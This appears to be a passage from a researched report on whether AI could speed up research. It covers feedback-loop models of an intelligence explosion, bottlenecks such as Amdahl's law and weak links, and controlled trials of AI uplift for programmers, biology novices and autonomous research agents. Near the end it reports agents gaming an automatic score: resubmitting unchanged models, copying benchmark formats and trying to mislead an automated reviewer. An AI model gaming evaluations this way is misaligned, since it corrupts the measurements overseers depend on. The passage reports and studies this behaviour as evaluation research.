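The estimates partly measure different things. Those that cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, leave out much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Estimates that cover all stages include this progress but are harder to make because, since 2024, developers have published little about how much compute their models used. The estimates also count gains from better training data as gains from better algorithms, although developers may be able to make the data gains only once.

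Growth in research effort is just as uncertain. Staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. A proper average would weight each input by its share of spending, but no company publishes how much it spends on running AI models for its own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share is no longer tiny, total effort has grown faster than threefold, and the true r is lower than the table shows.

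The more fundamental problem is that developers were buying more computers throughout the period these estimates cover. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues work out the most extreme version, in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to exploit them. In that case, a value of r estimated from a decade of rapidly growing compute would be a poor guide to what happens on a fixed stock of chips.

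The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. That makes an explosion less likely but still possible, since r can exceed 1 even when β is above zero. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which the researcher Tom Davidson co-wrote, uses similar evidence but concludes that software progress is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation.

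### Several loops at once

AI currently does part of the research alongside people, which is harder to model than full automation. Cunningham and colleagues model it by breaking the feedback loop into steps and estimating the strength of each. A step's strength is an elasticity, the percentage by which its output changes when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, so one weak step weakens the entire loop. For example, if 1% better algorithms raised AI capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raised the rate of discovering better algorithms by 0.8%, the strength of this core loop would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

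Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly, since new ideas build on old ones but get harder to find. This effect has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.5 in the worked cases. The strengths of parallel loops add together, so the total in this example is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Because the total is below 1, progress would fade unless people kept adding staff or compute. If it were above 1, progress would accelerate without those additions, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

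To estimate the real values, the authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, a one-point gain on the index has corresponded to about 15% more training compute, and they assume that 15% better algorithms have the same effect. If r is 1, a lasting 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% better. Each one-point gain therefore produces another only if it raises research effort by at least 15%.

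They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. The authors also think that four is too high, and research effort rises by less than staff productivity because it also depends on compute. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

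This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because it depends on r being 1. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But technical workers in METR's survey reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2, which would give only 2% to 4% per point, below both thresholds. In a note for METR, Cunningham and colleagues describe the calibration as "very loose", call it a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

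The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the benefit per point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first 11 of the 16 points and four times as productive after all 16. The last five points would then have added about 22% each, well above the threshold, while the average stayed at 9%. Only repeated measurements could show that the benefit per point had crossed the threshold.

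### Growth spurts, narrow gains and money

Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. AI does best at the parts of AI research where a computer can easily check the result, such as making code run faster. If AI makes one of two equally costly training processes a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until a part that AI cannot improve holds it back.

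An acceleration could also stay narrow, because only the ability to improve algorithms feeds the core loop, and there may not be enough good training data for broader skills such as managing a project or judging a vague request. But gains could spill over if, for example, a system built to raise benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from much less data, which would help with almost everything. The authors consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and they expect it mainly in software, mathematics and similar fields.

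A slower set of feedback loops involves money. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and training data that make the next models more capable. These loops can make up for a core loop that is too weak on its own. They already operate within individual companies, although most AI developers' spending still comes from investors, whose willingness to pay depends on their expectations rather than on current sales. The loops could stall without enough power, capital or local consent for data centres.

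*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also considers feedback through hardware, since AI could help design better chips and eventually help build the factories that make them. Forethought thinks an acceleration that includes all these feedback loops will very likely happen eventually, even if one driven by software alone would die out. Each added loop takes longer to complete, so the broader acceleration would give people more time to respond than one driven by software alone.

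### Is the loop far too weak?

In September 2026, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, but he sees diminishing returns at every step of AI research. Davidson thinks an explosion in software alone is plausible. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), which he wrote with Thomas Houlden, uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. It concludes that full automation would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but gives only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

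Different values for how much AI helps researchers today could explain much of the gap between Naam's figure and that of Cunningham and colleagues. In their formula, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 index points. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, the loop is too weak by a factor of less than 2. The lower uplift figures are closer to METR's survey and may well be more accurate, but self-reports are weak evidence for either.

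Naam's best evidence from practice is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time, and they reached 80% reliability only for tasks of about 15 minutes. Based on test scores, one of OpenAI's recent models would have been expected to reach that reliability on tasks of about four hours. These results are a strong reason to doubt that full automation is close. They are weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because r depends on how research responds to more effort, which the reliability of today's models does not measure. Even a model that needs a person's help on half of its tasks may save that person a lot of time.

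He also points out that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. But a loop can start to amplify before the results show it, so steady progress is only modest evidence against a loop that has recently become stronger. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled also counts against his claim, although critics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* attribute the doubling to even faster growth in spending on compute.

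The more serious challenge to Davidson is about λ. He assumes that every gain in efficiency goes into running more artificial researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviewed experiments with many agents working in parallel and found that extra agents solve many problems sooner but soon stop helping much with harder ones. If that holds for AI research, λ could be well below 0.6, and in the worked cases a fall to 0.4 is enough to turn a runaway into a fade. But the experiments are few, as Naam acknowledges, and agents that all work on the same problem differ from a research organization that divides up thousands of separate experiments. A developer could also use the efficiency gains to run fewer, more capable systems.

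Davidson's argument also depends on training gains carrying over to running the models. A usually measures training efficiency, but the size of the artificial workforce depends on how much each researcher costs to run. If a fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubled the number of researchers, λ would in effect be halved, and a value of 0.6 would no longer exceed a β of 0.5. Developers know how their training and running costs have changed from one model to the next, and publishing both sets of figures would let outsiders check this assumption without waiting for full automation.

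## Slow steps that limit faster science

AI researchers test most of their ideas on computers, although they may have to wait for enough computers to become available. Researchers in medicine, chemistry and physics also have to wait for cells to grow, patients to recover and builders to finish a laboratory. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, the economist Alex Oettl (2026) attributes the difference to testing. An AI system can write and test software thousands of times without a physical experiment, but a new drug or chip has to be physically tested. These tests are a bottleneck, like the waiting in the battery chemist's project. A formula from computer engineering shows how much such steps limit the speed of the whole process.

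### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a program that the processors can share. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year drug project consists of four years of thinking, which includes choosing a target in the body, designing molecules and analysing data, and six years of experiments and trials. The share of the work that AI speeds up, p, is then 0.4. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks and the whole project takes 6.04 years, which is 1.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another two weeks. If the time for experiments and trials were also halved, the project would take 3.04 years, 3.3 times as fast as at the start.

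The formula gives the length of one project, not the output of a field. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI picked candidates well enough to double the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even though each trial would take just as long.

### Waiting for cells, patients and machines

Bacteria and other cells take days or weeks to grow, and animal experiments take months or more. These are rough estimates from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology. AI cannot make cells divide faster, but it can direct robots that grow thousands of cultures at once, which helps if the experiments are independent. If each experiment depends on the previous result, 20 two-week rounds take 40 weeks regardless of how many robots the laboratory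 owns.

Better predictions could reduce the number of rounds, and sometimes a prediction replaces the experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Finding them by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Will MacAskill co-wrote for Forethought. But a drug designer needs to know more than a protein's shape, and finding out what a molecule does in a living body still takes an experiment.

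Trials in people often take years, and Amodei attributes much of that time to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a large trial to distinguish that benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If AI finds much better drugs, trials could be smaller and finish recruiting sooner.

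Follow-up is harder to shorten. Observing a drug's effects after five years takes five years, and AI can only help run more trials at once, if there are enough patients. The alternative is to measure something that changes early and predicts the later outcome, such as a substance in the blood. Amodei guesses that reliable early measures for ageing may be the most important thing missing before lifespans could double. Early measures can mislead, though. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. A trial found in 1989 that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

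A missing instrument can hold up a field. Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first sent a beam around it in 2008. AI could speed up the design of the next collider and search old data during construction, but the tunnel and magnets would still take time to build. In the longer run, robots might build faster, and better instruments could shorten other experiments.

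People decide how long regulatory approval takes. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months. AI could prepare applications and help officials read them, and an agency with more staff could review more drugs at once. Governments would have to decide whether to remove a stage of the process, and to do so they would have to judge what it protects patients from.

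People also choose what to study and check the results. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers do certain calculations very quickly, while people still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. Mathematicians already have a backlog of unchecked AI proofs, but they can hand part of the checking to software. In a laboratory science, a thorough check usually means repeating the experiment, which takes about as long as the original. Checking is also the easiest step for a hurried team to skip, because the consequences may not appear until much later.

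### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber O-ring seals had stiffened in the cold. Better engines or computers could not have made up for a failed seal. Economists call a necessary part like this a weak link, and some have built models in which output depends mostly on whatever is scarcest.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to research itself. About two-thirds of research spending goes on people and one-third on machines, buildings and materials. In his main example, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, but a laboratory can also move its money. Suppose AI made everything in the machine third infinitely productive. Amdahl's law then gives a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on more researchers, which gives another factor of 1.5, or 2.25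 in total. The limit rises steeply as AI takes over tasks that people do now:

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Limit from Amdahl's law alone | Limit if the laboratory also moves its money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 80% | 7.5 times | 56 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 225 times |

All these limits assume infinitely good AI, so the differences between the rows depend only on how many tasks it can do. A system that is competent at most of a field's tasks could therefore speed up the field more than one that is brilliant at a few. The limits are lower if AI cannot replace the microscopes and buildings. If it improves only half of the machine third and takes over nothing else, the limit of 2.25 falls to 1.44.

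The last column suits some sciences better than others. Hiring more technicians cannot shorten a five-year follow-up, so drug development is likely to stay closer to the middle column. Jones chose his formula partly because of an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated how far strong members of a team make up for weak ones. In the typical field, strong members made up for weak ones about as little as the formula implies. The study looked at differences among human team members, and nobody knows whether the result applies to teams in which AI does most of the work.

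Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) use weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I* to estimate how much AI could raise economic output. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. They calculate that if AI made software infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The gain from making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of the economy, depends heavily on that elasticity. Output would rise by about 19% at 0.3, the value they prefer, and by half at 0.5. At 0.75 it would more than triple.

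They also simulate an economy in which automation helps produce the ideas for further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The authors warn that the paper is preliminary and its numbers may change. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest case but expects at least 30%, because automation could come earlier than the model allows.

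The best evidence for weak links is the history of computing in the United States. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870. But computers took over a limited range of tasks and left people to do the rest, so this history is a good guide to AI only if AI also leaves many necessary tasks to people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to how much each side thinks such bottlenecks constrain it.

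### Ideas that take more people to find

A field can also slow down when none of its steps gets slower, because each new advance takes more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth that research produced with the number of researchers it took. Engineers have doubled the density of computer chips about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips, or progress per researcher, fell by about 7% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in other industries, products and firms. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their finding that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

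This is the main empirical support for the assumption, common in models of AI research, that ideas get harder to find. Growth can still stay steady if research effort doubles every 13 years. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that readers outside academic economics have often misunderstood the study on this point. But if science went ten times faster, it would also use up the easier ideas ten times faster, and effort would have to double about every 16 months.

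How much AI could help depends on why ideas have become harder to find. One explanation, which Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009, is that knowledge accumulates while each person can learn only so much, so researchers specialize ever more narrowly. An AI system trained on many fields could remove much of that difficulty. It would help less if the remaining discoveries require larger trials or bigger particle accelerators.

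### A century in a decade

Amodei thinks AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That period would begin with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, run in millions of copies, and work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on lengthy experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He therefore expects that AI could make such discoveries at least ten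 times as often.

The history of CRISPR also shows how long the later steps take. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could use it to cut DNA where they chose, and the first treatment based on it was approved in late 2023. Even if AI had supplied the idea instantly, those eleven years would have exceeded Amodei's decade. Amodei responds that drugs that work very well get through the process much faster, in about a year, as the covid vaccines did. But the vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many participants caught the virus within months, and a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's takes longer to test.

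Amodei acknowledges several limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some research takes a certain number of experiments, each building on the last. His forecast depends on many lines of research running in parallel and each succeeding within a few attempts.

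*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion for technology in general by counting research effort. It estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take at least 600 times today's effort by the end of the decade. The findings of Bloom and colleagues suggest about 2,000 times. If research productivity halves every 13 years, effort must grow about 200-fold to sustain normal progress for a century, and making that progress ten times faster takes ten times as much effort. In Forethought's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of all human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

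The paper concedes that drug trials, experiments that must be done in sequence, and shortages of laboratory equipment would slow progress. To allow for them, it raises the effort required to 10,000 times today's, still far below ten million. This allowance is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. In the drug project, the trials would take six years whether the thinking went 100 or ten million times faster.

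Forethought's better replies describe how researchers would adapt. They could get more out of existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the ones they still need. They could also build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots. These changes could plausibly speed up materials science or the early stages of drug design, but they would do much less for a trial that has to follow patients for years.

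Forethought also points out that average progress does not depend on the slowest field. By its measure, the world could see a century of progress in a decade even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. Benjamin Jones thinks the slow fields matter more than this. Cheaper software adds little to an economy that is short of energy or housing, and curing heart disease extends life only until people die of something else. The two views differ partly in what they measure, since Forethought counts new knowledge and technology while Jones looks at how much better off people would be.

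Rapid progress in a few fields may be enough to create safety risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Charles Jones writes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but make its dangers arrive sooner. For example, a hospital needs its power supply, staff, medicines and records to all work, but an attacker who uses AI to break into its computers only has to disable one of them.

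## Controlled tests of whether AI speeds up research work

Estimates of how far AI could speed up research depend on how much it helps with the steps it can already do. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. Some randomly choose which people or tasks get AI help and compare the results with work done without it. Others have AI agents work alone and grade what they produce. The results range from a slowdown to a speed-up of more than fiftyfold, depending on the task and how recent the model was.

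### What random assignment adds

Suppose a programmer uses AI for half of her tasks and finishes those sooner. She may have chosen tasks that suited AI or that were easy anyway. Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't has a similar problem, since the keenest users may be faster to begin with. A randomized controlled trial addresses this by choosing at random, for each task or each person, whether to allow AI. Easy tasks are then split about evenly between the two conditions, so if there are enough tasks, any large difference in speed probably comes from AI.

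Researchers also need a good measure of success. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of ordinary programming work in which AI raised output by 14% to 51%. These studies counted things like lines of code, but AI may use more lines to do the same job.

Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem, but the task may be unusually easy for AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Participants wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues object that most programming is very different from this task, and that the model had probably been trained on many similar servers.

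### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Becker and his colleagues at METR ran their own trial using real work. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to one of those two conditions. When AI was allowed, participants could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. Tasks took two hours on average, including any changes another programmer requested in review, so careless work did not save time.

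Participants predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is much less certain than its direction. Experts' predictions were even less accurate. On average, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

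Screen recordings suggest why AI slowed the participants down. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the models did not follow. METR found evidence for five such causes but warns that it had too little data to be sure of any of them.

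Participants also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would probably have reported a gain, even though the work took longer.

The trial had few participants, and its results may not apply to new projects or to people working on unfamiliar code. It also tested models from the first half of 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now. Its finding that participants misjudged the effect may hold for longer, because they did so even after many hours of using the tools.

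### Participants who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
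| Late 2025, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates were more favourable to AI, although both intervals still include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

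A trial can understate how much time AI saves if participants hold back tasks that AI would speed up. In a hypothetical case, a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. If she submits all ten, the trial should find that AI saves 20% of her time. If she holds back three of the four that AI helps with, it should find a saving of only 7%. Random assignment does not correct this, because it covers only the tasks she submits.

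Another problem was that one participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

METR thinks its figures probably understate the speed-up, but cannot tell by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, tried assumptions about the missing tasks and programmers that deliberately favoured large gains. Under those assumptions, the overall speed-up rose from 6% to about 20%. The 20% figure was meant to explore how much selection could matter and is not the author's best guess.

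METR decided to change the design, but each alternative has drawbacks. Paying more for shorter, more intensive sessions might persuade people to work without AI, but short sessions would exclude long projects. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop participants from withholding any, but it would make the work less realistic. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. METR also plans to use surveys and records of how programmers use AI in their normal work.

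### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work also takes physical skill, which a language model can describe but not provide. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers chose tasks that represent skills needed to produce a virus, because governments and AI companies worry that AI could help untrained people misuse biology.

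The trial ran from June to August 2025 and had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

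The trial's preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models from mid-2025 clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But with only nine successes, the trial could not measure a smaller effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

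Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of the trial's five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices would complete a task without AI, about 43% would complete it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 79%. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

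This is only suggestive evidence of a modest benefit, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates and the range includes no effect. The upper end of the range is more useful, since it makes a gain much larger than 2.6 times unlikely for novices using these models. For the core sequence, the same model's estimate is only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be a mistake to cube 1.42 and conclude that AI almost triples the chance of completing it.

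AI seems to have been most useful for getting started. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The models gave clear instructions for some tasks but often got essential details wrong for another. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group found AI less useful at the end than near the beginning.

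A test done on a computer had a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding questions about biology from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differ in several ways, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to physical skill alone. Neither provides much evidence about experienced biologists, who already have that skill and might gain more from help with planning or analysis.

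### Agents with an open question

In these trials, people did the work and AI helped. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project themselves. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could grade the results. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

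One question was how developers can control the personality a language model displays. The other was how to detect when a prediction model's input data no longer resembles the data it learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had internet access, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. They had five days, which the researchers extended to six because the first drafts were weak. The original authors rejected both final papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

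The agents handled the engineering well, although most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. Kirgis et al. found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make the papers look better, and the agents dropped attractive claims that failed a test.

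The agents were much worse at deciding what to do next. The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests on unrealistic data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no method of this kind works, a conclusion that one of its reviewers called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

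The researchers repeated the data question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in software OpenAI made for it. This agent found a realistic dataset but again produced nothing new. It also had the opposite problem with money, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final experiments and the writing.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. They released the reviews and much of the record of the agents' work so that others could check their judgement.

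A more important limit is that the study had no human researchers attempt the same questions in six days, and some might have failed too. The study also tested whether agents can replace researchers, which is different from testing whether they speed up researchers' work. A researcher who checked on the agent after five hours could have told it to explore further, and might still have saved weeks of engineering.

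### Agents with a score to raise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a much narrower kind of problem. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and the study covered ten known ways they fail to do so, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). All ten already had benchmarks, so a computer could score each attempted fix.

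Five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an automated check of its code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

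The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method closed, combined across three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but none on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%, so the agents could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

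For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

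Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures and gave each person up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

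In a fairer comparison, an agent started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose its own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. When people had already defined the problem and supplied tests, the agents did not seem to need human guidance on where to start.

Agents can also cheat to raise an automatic score. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported came from these attempts.

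The largest gains come from a still narrower task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

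As Anthropic itself says, the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speed-up. A speed-up that large is possible only if the original code was very inefficient, and engineers have already tuned the code for large training runs. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code.

### Choosing the question

The shadow evaluations and the alignment study both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model does not explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. A more likely explanation is that only one of the two gave the agents an automatic score. With a score, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best, losing half an hour on a bad idea. When the question is open, the agent has to recognize for itself that an idea is bad, or that one failed test was too small to be conclusive. But the studies also differed in the length of their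 experiments and in the software around the model, and two rejected papers are not enough to establish a general rule.

METR's first trial falls somewhere in between, because a computer can test whether new code works, but the projects also had standards that were harder to check. In preliminary tests on some of the same tasks, METR found that agents working alone could often write the central part of the code but left out required elements such as documentation.

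AI's judgement may be improving. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a bad next step, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's. The best model's suggestions were judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

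How much this weakness matters depends on how much of AI research consists of open questions. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work that AI already does well. If so, agents could greatly speed up the field even if people still chose all the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much developing the most capable models depends on open-ended research.

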